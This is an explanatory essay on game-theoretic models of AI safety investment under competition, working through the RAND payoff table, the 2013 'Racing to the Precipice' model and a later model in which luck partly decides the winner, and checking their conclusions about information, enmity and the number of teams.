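# Game-theoretic models of safety investment under competition: testing simple race models against more realistic settings

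## What race models are and how they can be tested

In a technology race, several teams compete to build the same technology first, and coming first is worth much more than coming second. A team may be a company, a laboratory or a state. If the technology is dangerous, every team faces a trade-off between safety and speed. Testing and research into possible failures make disaster less likely, but they use time, staff and money that could have gone into finishing sooner. A race model describes this trade-off mathematically. The modeller specifies the teams, the choices open to each and how much each values the possible outcomes, and then works out which choices follow.

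*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a common starting point, models a race to build artificial intelligence. It concludes that more teams, more hostility between them and more information about who is ahead all tend to make disaster more likely. These are broad conclusions to draw from a model with only three or four symbols. Some may hold for almost any race, while others may depend on an equation chosen for convenience. Telling which is which takes a systematic approach, and it helps to start with an even smaller model.

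### A race in one table

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two countries competing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a fast one that shifts resources away from managing risk. Exactly one country wins the race, and its payoff is A, while the loser's is B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, the careful country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one goes fast, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

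Game theorists call the decision-makers players and the values of the outcomes payoffs. If A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1, values chosen only for illustration, a careful team facing a fast rival has an expected payoff of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 − 1 = 3, and the fast rival has an expected payoff of 7. The other cells are calculated the same way, and each lists Team 1's payoff first.

| | Team 2 careful | Team 2 fast |
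|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Team 1 fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Team 2 is careful, Team 1 gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If Team 2 goes fast, Team 1 gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. So Team 1 does better by going fast whatever Team 2 does. The same holds for Team 2, so both go fast and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The fast-fast cell is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which neither team gains by changing its own choice alone.

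Now raise c to 3. Two careful teams still get 6 each, but a team that goes fast alone gets 5, so it has no reason to break ranks. Careful-careful has become an equilibrium. Fast-fast remains one too, because a team that slows down alone drops from 3 to 1. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a game of this shape a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In the RAND model the switch from one game to the other comes where

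c = (½ − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is the extra chance of winning from going faster, multiplied by the difference in payoff between winning and losing. With the numbers above, it equals 2.

A comparative static is a conclusion about which way an outcome moves when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. The formula implies that a bigger gap between winning and losing widens the range of costs over which racing is the only equilibrium, and that a larger x narrows it. Above the boundary there are two equilibria, so raising the cost past it makes mutual caution possible but does not guarantee it.

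### Why the models stay small

Anyone can check the result of a four-parameter model by hand and see what produced it. If the model has twenty parameters, the modeller may need a computer to find the equilibrium, and may then learn that risk goes up without being able to explain why. *Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) distinguishes approximations from caricatures. An approximation's assumptions are close enough to the truth that its conclusions should be roughly true as well, while a caricature deliberately distorts a situation to isolate one feature of it. Most race models look like caricatures. Nobody believes, for example, that a laboratory picks its safety policy once, from only two options. Armstrong and colleagues listed several possible refinements of their model in a footnote, but judged the simple version "enough to gain useful insights".

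Each assumption in a small model can strongly affect the results, and it can be hard to notice which one is responsible. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, gives the example of a model in which the team that spends more on capability is certain to win. If two teams are level, either can guarantee victory by moving a tiny part of its budget from safety to capability, which adds almost no danger. Any team would do this, and its rival would respond in the same way. The resulting race to the bottom comes from the assumption that even a tiny lead in spending guarantees victory.

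The post's author then replaced the cliff with a chance of winning, p, that rises smoothly with spending. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two teams' safety levels (the chance that each one's technology works without disaster), let a be the value to Team 1 of its own safe victory, let b be the value to it of the rival's, and count disaster as zero. Team 1 expects p·a·s₁ + (1 − p)·b·s₂, and a small cut in safety pays only if

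relative fall in s₁ < relative rise in p × (1 − b·s₂ / a·s₁).

Racing is no longer inevitable and now depends on the values in the bracket. If the rival is equally safe and its victory is worth 60 percent as much as one's own, the bracket is 0.4, and improving the odds of winning by 1 percent justifies giving up at most 0.4 percent of safety. If the rival is so careful that b·s₂ exceeds a·s₁, the bracket is negative and cutting corners never helps.

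### Four kinds of conclusion

Modellers draw conclusions of different strengths from the same equations. The weakest is a claim about direction, such as "more teams raise the risk". Because it contains no numbers, it can still hold when the model's numbers are moderately wrong. A change in the equations could reverse it, though, so the way to test it is to rebuild the model in a more general form and check whether the direction stays the same. *Comparing Optima* (Milgrom, 1994) shows that when an optimum trades a benefit against a cost, many directions derived under simplifying assumptions about the benefit also hold in general. That result concerns maximisation, whereas teams in a race react to each other. *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) addresses this harder case, including games with several equilibria, and offers a formal way to identify which assumptions are "critical"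 to a conclusion.

A ranking orders whole situations by danger. It can change with the parameters even when the direction of an effect does not. In the 2013 model, less enmity always means less risk, whatever the teams know. But when enmity is at its highest, a race in which each team knows only its own capability is safer than one in which every team knows every team's capability, and this order can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little. Testing a ranking therefore requires computing the risk in both situations across the whole range of parameters and checking whether their order changes. Payoff tables often give only a ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, assign 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint alone, and warn readers not to put much weight on anything except the order.

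Predictions about the size of an effect are harder to test. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule on the share of computing power that goes into research would lengthen it to 69 months. Only the 69 months is a result. The 18 months is an input, taken from another group's worked example along with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan fitted the laboratories' eagerness to win so that they would choose that pace. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Testing a predicted size requires measuring the inputs, or at least varying them. For example, if the 18-month input is reduced to less than about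 13 months, no degree of eagerness makes the laboratories choose the research share that Gan assumed.

Race models are also used to make policy recommendations. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before. Turning that conclusion into advice requires a standard for what counts as better. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Advice also requires predicting how teams would behave under rules nobody has tried. Gibbard and Varian argue that extrapolating to a new situation requires some connection between the accuracy of a model's assumptions and the accuracy of its conclusions. A good record of matching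 past behaviour does not establish that connection by itself, so a test of a policy conclusion has to examine the assumptions directly, especially those about what the policy would change and what it would leave unchanged.

### Three ways to change a model

Raising c from 1 to 3 changed a parameter's value, and replacing the cliff with a slope changed the form of an equation. A modeller can also change who acts, when they act and what they know when they do. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008), a philosophy of science paper on predator-prey models, uses a similar scheme that distinguishes parameter, structural and representational robustness. Parameter robustness concerns changes of value, and structural robustness covers much of the rest of the changes described here. Representational robustness concerns redoing the model in another medium, for instance by simulating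 individual animals instead of using equations for whole populations.

Changes to players, timing and knowledge are kept separate because they can produce outcomes that the original model could not represent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can reset their speed at every date, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can move, a possibility that cannot be examined in a model where firms choose only once, at the start.

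*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) starts from earlier findings that a small amount of incomplete information can keep players from ever choosing an equilibrium, even one from which each would strictly lose by deviating.

### The steps of a theoretical test

The RAND table is small enough to test in full. It subtracts the whole cost c from both teams' payoffs if either team goes fast, even if the careful team wins. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter.

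The first step is to nest the simple model in a more general one. In the general model, λ is the share of c that still falls on both teams when a careful team beats a fast one. Setting λ = 1 gives back the original table, and setting λ = 0 makes the danger depend only on the winner. Nesting guarantees that any difference in the results comes from λ alone.

Setting λ = 0 relaxes that one assumption, with A, B and x kept at their earlier values. A team that goes fast alone wins three times in four, so it now brings an expected cost of ¾c. Going fast against a careful rival is worthwhile as long as ¾c is below 2, which moves the boundary from c = 2 to about 2.67. There is also a new boundary at c = 8. A careful team facing a fast one wins a quarter of the time, which removes a quarter of the danger. When c is above 8, this is worth more than the better odds of winning it would get by going fast,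 so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Higher cost still favours caution, but the original table's result that mutual racing is an equilibrium at every cost was a by-product of how the model assigned the cost.

Relaxing some of a model's assumptions leaves the boundary where it was. In a 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides either build or pause, and nothing happens if both pause. A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that chance is 10 percent. This boundary does not depend on how bad the rival's victory would be or on the odds of winning when both build, because it comes from comparing building alone with nobody building.

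Modellers also have to change assumptions together, because changing them one at a time can hide their combined effect. In the RAND table with c = 5, setting λ = 0 leaves mutual racing in place, since 5 is below 8. Halving the gap between winning and losing, with A = 8 and B = 4, also leaves it in place if λ is still 1. Making both changes lowers the upper boundary to 4, and mutual racing disappears. Gan had the same difficulty in estimating how much racing is due to the contest for the prize and how much to the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

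Algebra cannot settle which side of the boundary real cases lie on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives explicit thresholds for two states that can race or pause. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and luck plays a small part, then a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the better choice even against a racing rival. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as evidence that the world is moving towards the first threshold. These suggest that concern is rising, but they do not provide a ratio to compare with 1.6.

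Several kinds of evidence can help test race models. Simulations replace perfectly calculating teams with ones that copy, learn or err, which can show whether a population would ever reach the equilibrium. Calibration, as in Gan's model, bases parameters on outside figures. Comparing separately built models guards against conclusions that depend on one false assumption, though Kuorikoski et al. deny that this is empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. In experiments, people play the race themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) used a game in which, if teams must be always safe or always unsafe, the equilibria change at known risk levels of about 0.515 and 0.921. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports what frontier language models do in the same game. Only observations of real races involve the real stakes,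 but each race happens once, and all its parameters change at the same time.

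## The baseline model of 2013, worked through

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. A journal version followed in 2016, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* still cites it a decade later. The model is short enough to work through in full, and doing so shows that the claims in the report's summary are stronger than its formulas support.

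### The set-up

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

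A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. In its example, e = 0.4, so a rival's safe victory has a payoff of 0.6 and is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

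Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and the capability range µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 0.5, the most capable team possible scores −0.5 when it takes complete precautions, and it loses to a team with no capability that skips every precaution and scores 0. If µ is 10, one point is only a tenth of the range, and a team can rarely win by being reckless.

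Every derivation below uses the value of winning instead of losing. Suppose a team and its closest rival both have safety level s. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is e·s. When everyone is careless, this difference is small because the winner will probably cause a disaster. This keeps safety from falling to zero in most versions of the race. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the related point that nobody in the race Bostrom describes would take precautions if they had only drawbacks, with or without competition.

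Each team maximises its expected payoff, and the model describes the resulting equilibrium without describing how teams reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it in small steps, each cutting its safety slightly in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

### No information

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

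All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than that. The chance of such a near miss is ε/µ, however many rivals there are, and each near miss turned into a win is worth e·s. The cost falls on the races the team would have won anyway. Those happen with probability 1/n, and in them disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

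e·s / µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ / (e·n).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so once µ reaches e·n every team takes complete precautions. The risk of disaster is

1 − µ / (e·n) if µ < e·n, and 0 otherwise.

The derivation also shows why adding teams increases the danger in this model. A team's gain from a small cut in safety does not depend on n, but the expected harm to the team shrinks as n grows, because a team that will probably lose the race is unlikely to cause a disaster through its own recklessness.

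### Private information

Now each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It follows a rule, s(x), that gives a safety level for every capability it might have, instead of choosing a single number. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's score rises with its capability even after the reduction for safety precautions. They argue in a footnote that otherwise a capable team would do better to destroy part of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

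A cut of ε again costs ε times the probability of winning. The gain is harder to calculate, because more capable teams also take more precautions, which squeezes the scores together. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′, two teams whose capabilities differ by 1 have scores that differ by only 1 − s′. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

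e·s·(n − 1) = x·(1 − s′).

A straight line through zero solves this equation:

s(x) = x / k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1).

Safety rises with capability and reaches 1 at x = k, so k is the capability above which a team takes no risks. With two teams and e = 0.5, k is 1.5. To get the overall risk, one averages 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner:

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)k) if µ < k, and kⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ k.

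The expression for µ ≥ k is the product of (k/µ)ⁿ, the chance that all n teams are below the threshold, and 1/(n + 1), the average risk when they are.

### Public information

When everyone's capability is known, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to go more than Δ below the leader's safety level, so the AI it would win with works with probability s_top − Δ at best. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)·s_top. It therefore stays behind as long as

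s_top − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s_top, which simplifies to s_top ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still discourages the runner-up, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers this result as the limiting case of a model with luck. It also gives the runner-up's safety level, which the 2013 report leaves out, as 1 − e times the leader's. When the gap is smaller than e, these choices make the two scores equal, so the equilibrium relies on the leader winning ties.

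Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) if µ < e,

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ e.

The average gap is µ/(n + 1), which explains the part the two lines share. The extra term corrects for gaps wider than e, where the leader has already reached complete safety.

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took complete precautions. The cuts in safety therefore don't change who wins. They only raise the risk, which lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. Bova and colleagues show for public information that, before capabilities are known, each team's expected payoff is proportional to expected safety, and the same reasoning covers the other two cases. With two teams and e = 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.75 if both are completely safe. At µ = 1, it falls to 0.44 under public information and 0.33 under private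 information.

### Two worked examples

The table gives the risk of disaster, in percent, at e = 0.5. Cutting corners can easily decide the race when µ = 1, but capability usually decides it when µ = 6.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, two teams** | 0 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
| **µ = 1, five teams** | 60.0 | 72.2 | 67.2 |
| **µ = 6, two teams** | 0 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
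| **µ = 6, five teams** | 0 | 0.5 | 18.7 |

The top row is easy to check by hand. Under no information, e·n is 1, which equals µ, so both teams are just willing to take complete precautions. Under private information, a team with capability x chooses s = x/1.5. The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so average safety is 4/9 and the risk is 5/9, or 55.6 percent. Under public information, the formula gives a risk of 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.5³/1.5 = 5/12, or 41.7 percent.

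For two teams at µ = 6, the threshold k is still 1.5, a quarter of the range. The winner has taken a risk only if both teams are below k, which happens in 1 of 16 races. The average risk in those races is one third, so the overall risk is 1/48, or 2.1 percent. With five teams, k rises to 3, half the range, so each team is more willing to take risks. But the winner has taken a risk only if all five are below k, which happens in 1 of 32 races. The average risk in those races is one sixth, so the overall risk is 1/192, or 0.5 percent.

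Under public information, the leader takes risks only when the runner-up is less than 0.5 behind. At µ = 6, this happens in 16 percent of races with two teams and 35 percent with five, because the runner-up is more likely to be close to the leader when there are more teams. In those races, the leader's AI is on average slightly more likely to fail than to work, so the overall risk is 8.1 percent with two teams and 18.7 percent with five.

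### What the model implies about information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. In many of its examples, an enemy or competitor learns something and gains while someone else loses. The race model describes a less familiar case in which every team learns something and each is worse off on average.

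In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues state without conditions that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. The part about their own capabilities is correct. For all values of e, n and µ, the risk is at least as high with private information as with no information. The risk with public information is also at least as high as with no information.

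The claim that knowing more about rivals increases the risk is wrong for much of the model. In the top row of the table, telling both teams everything lowers the risk from 55.6 to 41.7 percent. "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges in its body that public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low, and even suggests encouraging teams to share more in such cases. Its abstract and conclusion leave the exception out.

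The exception also covers more cases than "low µ and low e". With two teams and µ below e, the risk is 1 − µ/(3e) under public information and 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) under private information, so public information is safer whenever enmity e is below its maximum of 1. At e = 1, the two risks are equal up to µ = 1, and private information is safer only above that.

For two teams and enmity up to about 0.62, the changeover comes at

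µ = ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

(Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube on the first bracket, which appears to be a slip, since the 2013 formulas give a square.) The changeover is at µ = 5/3 when e = 0.5 and at about µ = 2.2 when e = 0.25, so friendlier teams benefit from openness over a wider range of µ. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5/3, the risk is 27 percent whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. Any two-team race at e = 0.5 with a higher risk than this under private information would become safer if the teams knew each other's capabilities. The warning about information therefore holds only in the safer races.

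At high µ, private information is much safer than public information. The winner then takes risks only if every team has low capability, and the chance of that falls with the nth power of µ. Under public information, a close race is enough to make the winner take risks, and the chance of one falls only roughly in proportion to 1/µ. At µ = 1, no team is above the threshold under private information, and even the most capable team possible, unable to see its rival's capability, chooses a safety level of only two thirds. But public information reveals a gap of more than 0.5 in a quarter of two-team races, and the leader then takes complete precautions.

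### What the model implies about the number of teams

In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write cautiously that extra teams "can" increase the danger. In the introduction, they list reducing the number of teams among the things that help, without qualification. In the conclusion, they qualify this claim with "in most situations".

The exception is the private-information column at µ = 6, where going from two teams to five cuts the risk by three quarters. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. This reversal matters less than the one about information because the races it affects are already fairly safe, with a risk of about 5 percent for both two and five teams at that point. At µ = 1, extra teams increase the risk in every column.

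The report also states that extra teams "strictly" increase the danger under no information and public information. This is slightly too strong for the no-information case, because at µ = 6 and e = 0.5 the risk stays at zero until there are more than 12 teams.

These exceptions affect the policy advice. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, and they add that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities. They also recommend more information sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy when either is high. Following that advice requires knowing roughly where µ lies, but they give no way to measure it. Bova and colleagues interpret µ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, a helpful definition that is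 hard to turn into a number. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, which is one of the ways they suggest to lower enmity.

In the model, raising µ never increases the risk, whatever the teams know and however many there are. The effect of enmity is the one other comparative static that has no exceptions.

### Assumptions open to challenge

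The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" because it requires teams to know exactly how research effort turns into results. The assumption matters most under public information, where it creates the same cliff as in the forum post's spending example. A leader almost level with the runner-up has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front. The next section covers races in which luck also plays a part.

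The model also treats the winner as the only source of risk. The paper argues that a team which causes a disaster first, by taking fewer precautions, has by definition won the race to build the first AI. That works if the danger appears only when the finished system is switched on, but it does not cover accidents during development. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the space race, in which the United States failed with a satellite test in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. If each test had carried a risk to everyone, the precautions of teams that went on to lose would have mattered too.

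All teams share a single value of e, so no team can be more hostile than the rest, and a laboratory minds losing to a friendly neighbour as much as losing to a hostile state. Disaster is also equally bad for every team. Bova and colleagues note that this assumption could still fit a disaster short of extinction, such as one that led to a complete ban on the technology, but it would not fit an accident that ruined one company and left its rivals in business.

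Teams choose once, at the same time. In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team gradually lowers its precautions, but the equations don't model change over time. This affects the one part of the information claim that the formulas supported. A real team that learns how capable it is may also learn that its system is close to being dangerous, and its leaders may become more careful. This can't happen in the model, because a team that learns its capability learns nothing about how bad a disaster would be or how likely its precautions are to fail.

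A related assumption is that everyone knows the risk. The safety level s is the exact probability that the AI works. A team choosing s = 0.9 knows it is accepting a 10 percent chance of disaster, and under public information its rivals can work this out too. The model cannot represent a team that wrongly believes its precautions are complete.

Finally, the model caps enmity (e) at 1. Armstrong and colleagues accept that teams might hate each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's success, but leave this case out of their report. Under public information the cap makes no difference, because at e = 1 the runner-up has already cut its safety to zero in an attempt to overtake and cannot go lower. Under no information the cap does matter, because the formula s = µ/(e·n) still applies above e = 1 and safety keeps falling as enmity rises.

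### Refinements proposed by the authors and early readers

Armstrong and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. In a footnote on refinements, they suggest making information about capabilities uncertain, letting enmity differ between teams, adding uncertainty about safety levels and final outcomes, and replacing the jump to equilibrium with a process that develops over time. They did not work out how any of these changes would affect their conclusions.

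Early readers also suggested running the race over several rounds, so that a team's choices in one round would reveal something about its capability and its view of the risk before the next, and adding a government regulator as a parameter. Some wondered whether a realistic version might have two equilibria, one where every team is careful and one where every team rushes, much as a bank is sound as long as nobody panics. Others objected that the model includes what a team gains by skipping precautions but not what it loses in reputation, and that a model without the reasons for caution will naturally produce a race to the bottom.

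Miles Brundage, in comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, questioned the model's assumption that every bit of safety slows a team down, because he doubted that safety and capability were so separate in practice. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. In that case the score would not be c − s, and some precautions would help a team at least as much as they slowed it, even during a race. Brundage thought the model probably too simple to fit reality and valued it mainly as a way to probe assumptions and inspire richer models.

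A participant in the same discussion replied that this missed the point. They argued that no intervention is needed where customers or engineering needs already push teams towards safety, so the cases worth studying are those where incentives discourage it. This is a reasonable defence of using the model to identify where trouble might arise, but it does not help estimate how likely trouble is. Estimating that requires knowing how many of the important precautions slow a team down, and the 2013 model assumes that all of them do.

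## What teams know, and how far luck decides the winner

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) calls both assumptions extreme and replaces each with a parameter. This draft became the journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which is the most direct test of the 2013 model so far. The article has only two teams but otherwise keeps the 2013 set-up, and it includes the two-team version of the 2013 model as a special case.

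### A race that luck can decide

Economists use the term contest success function for a rule that turns competitors' efforts into chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic one. If a team's score is d points above its rival's, then

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 99 percent of the time at m = 50. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m goes to infinity, any lead at all is enough, which is the 2013 rule.

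This formula results if each team's score gets a random bonus from a suitable distribution and the higher total wins. The difference between the two teams' bonuses then has a standard deviation of about 1.8/m, or 0.36 points at m = 5. Another common contest success function uses the ratio of the two efforts, but it fits badly here because capability minus safety can be zero or negative.

Complete safety sets a team back one point. If two teams are equally capable, and one takes every precaution while the other takes none, the reckless team wins 73 percent of the time at m = 1, 88 percent at m = 2 and 99.3 percent at m = 5. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe m = 5 as moderate, although the reckless team is almost sure to win at that value.

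### How luck changes the incentive to cut corners

Start with two teams that know they are equally capable and have the same safety level s. A tiny cut of ε now raises a team's chance of winning by m·ε/4, and each extra win is still worth e·s. The expected cost is ε/2, as it was for two teams under no information, so in equilibrium

s = 2 / (e·m), or 1 if that is smaller.

In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions. When luck also affects who wins, even the bitterest rivals (e = 1) take every precaution until m reaches 2, even though a reckless team would then beat a careful one 88 percent of the time. They stay careful because the technology a reckless team wins with will probably fail.

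When no team knows any capability, both choose the same safety level,

s = µ / (2·e·R), or 1 if that is smaller.

R measures how much a small cut still matters. It rises from 0, when luck decides everything, to 1, when luck plays no part and the formula reduces to the 2013 formula for two teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues write R as a difference between two values of a probability distribution, which equals (2/(m·µ)) × ln cosh(m·µ/2). With the values from their main example (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), R is 0.76 at m = 4, and both teams are completely safe. At m = 7, R is 0.86 and the risk of disaster is 7 percent. The 2022 draft has a different formula, which in effect counts luck twice. For teams of equal capability, it gives 3/(e·m), while the published formula gives the correct value, 2/(e·m).

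Under public information, the equilibrium safety levels have no simple formula, but they satisfy two conditions. Let s₁ be the leader's safety, s₂ the runner-up's, and q the leader's chance of winning. Then s₁ − (1 − e)·s₂ = 1/(m·(1 − q)) and s₂ − (1 − e)·s₁ = 1/(m·q). If these would put s₁ above 1, which is complete safety, the leader stays at 1 and only the second condition applies. The table gives solutions for e = 0.9 and m = 7.

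| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 85% | 11% |

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in these rows. Teams that discover they are level cut their safety heavily, while discovering a wide gap makes the race much safer. At this level of enmity, only the leader competes less when the gap is wide, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the effect as states competing less when they are far apart. The runner-up is slightly more reckless than it would be in a level race, and the danger falls mainly because that team seldom wins.

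Under private information, each team follows a rule that sets its safety level according to its own capability. More capable teams take more precautions, as they did in 2013. The published formula for the rule is

s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that is smaller,

where the integral runs over every c up to x, and F(c) is the chance that a randomly drawn capability plus luck comes to less than c.

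### The published results

Two of the 2013 conclusions still hold. More enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the teams know, and the race is at least as safe when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, as when they have private or public information. Support for the second conclusion is uneven. The article states as a proposition that having no information is safer than having private information. For the comparison with public information, Emery and colleagues plot the difference at a few extreme values of e and µ and conclude that they can be "reasonably certain" the result holds everywhere.

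More decisive races are also usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. This is only partly true when information is public. For that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness (m) is infinite than when it is near zero, and they note that risk declines mildly above about m = 20. In their main example, risk is about 55 percent at m = 20 and 49.5 percent as m approaches infinity.

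Their best-known result is that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is decisive, with the order reversing below m = 6 in the main example. They explain that under public information, evenly matched teams cut safety because a tiny cut could decide the result, so a little luck makes such cuts much less tempting. Under private information, a team never knows whether the race is close, and its choice responds more slowly to m. They infer that openness about capabilities helps in the early stages of research, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

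This would be a substantial correction to the 2013 warning about information, and it deserves a check at both ends of the scale.

### Does the order really reverse?

At infinite m, the closed-form formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, they give a risk of 49.47 percent under private information and 49.48 percent under public information. The example is therefore almost exactly at the boundary where the two risks are equal, which for e = 0.9 is µ = 1.4395. The condition printed in the article has a misplaced cube and would put the boundary at µ = 2.84, implying that public information is safer in the main example even at infinite m.

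The problem at finite m is more serious. As µ shrinks to zero, all capabilities become the same and everyone knows it, so what the teams know can no longer make a difference. All three information conditions must then give the same safety level. The formulas for no information and public information both give 2/(e·m), but at e = 1 this is 2/m, while the private-information formula gives 1.39/m.

The discrepancy comes from a step in the 2022 draft's proof, which adds luck to the rival's capability and then has the rival choose its safety as if the total were its real capability. A lucky rival therefore behaves like a capable one. In the game as described, however, luck enters after both teams have chosen. The two versions agree when there is no luck, which is why the private formula reproduces the 2013 result exactly. The article has the same formula as the draft.

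Emery and colleagues establish the reversal with one numerical example, comparing expected safety at m = 4 and m = 7. (They print e = 0.2, but the numbers fit e = 0.9.) A direct calculation reproduces their public-information figures and, with their formula, their private-information figures. The last row of the table instead comes from solving the game numerically in its stated order, with luck drawn after the teams choose. All figures are percentages.

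| Risk of disaster, µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 | m = 4 | m = 7 | m = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| **Public information** | 31 | 47 | 49.5 |
| **Private information, published formula** | 36 | 45 | 49.5 |
| **Private information, solved in the stated order** | about 23 | about 38 | 49.5 |

With the published formula, the safety ranking of public and private information reverses between m = 4 and m = 7. In the last row, private information is much safer at both values.

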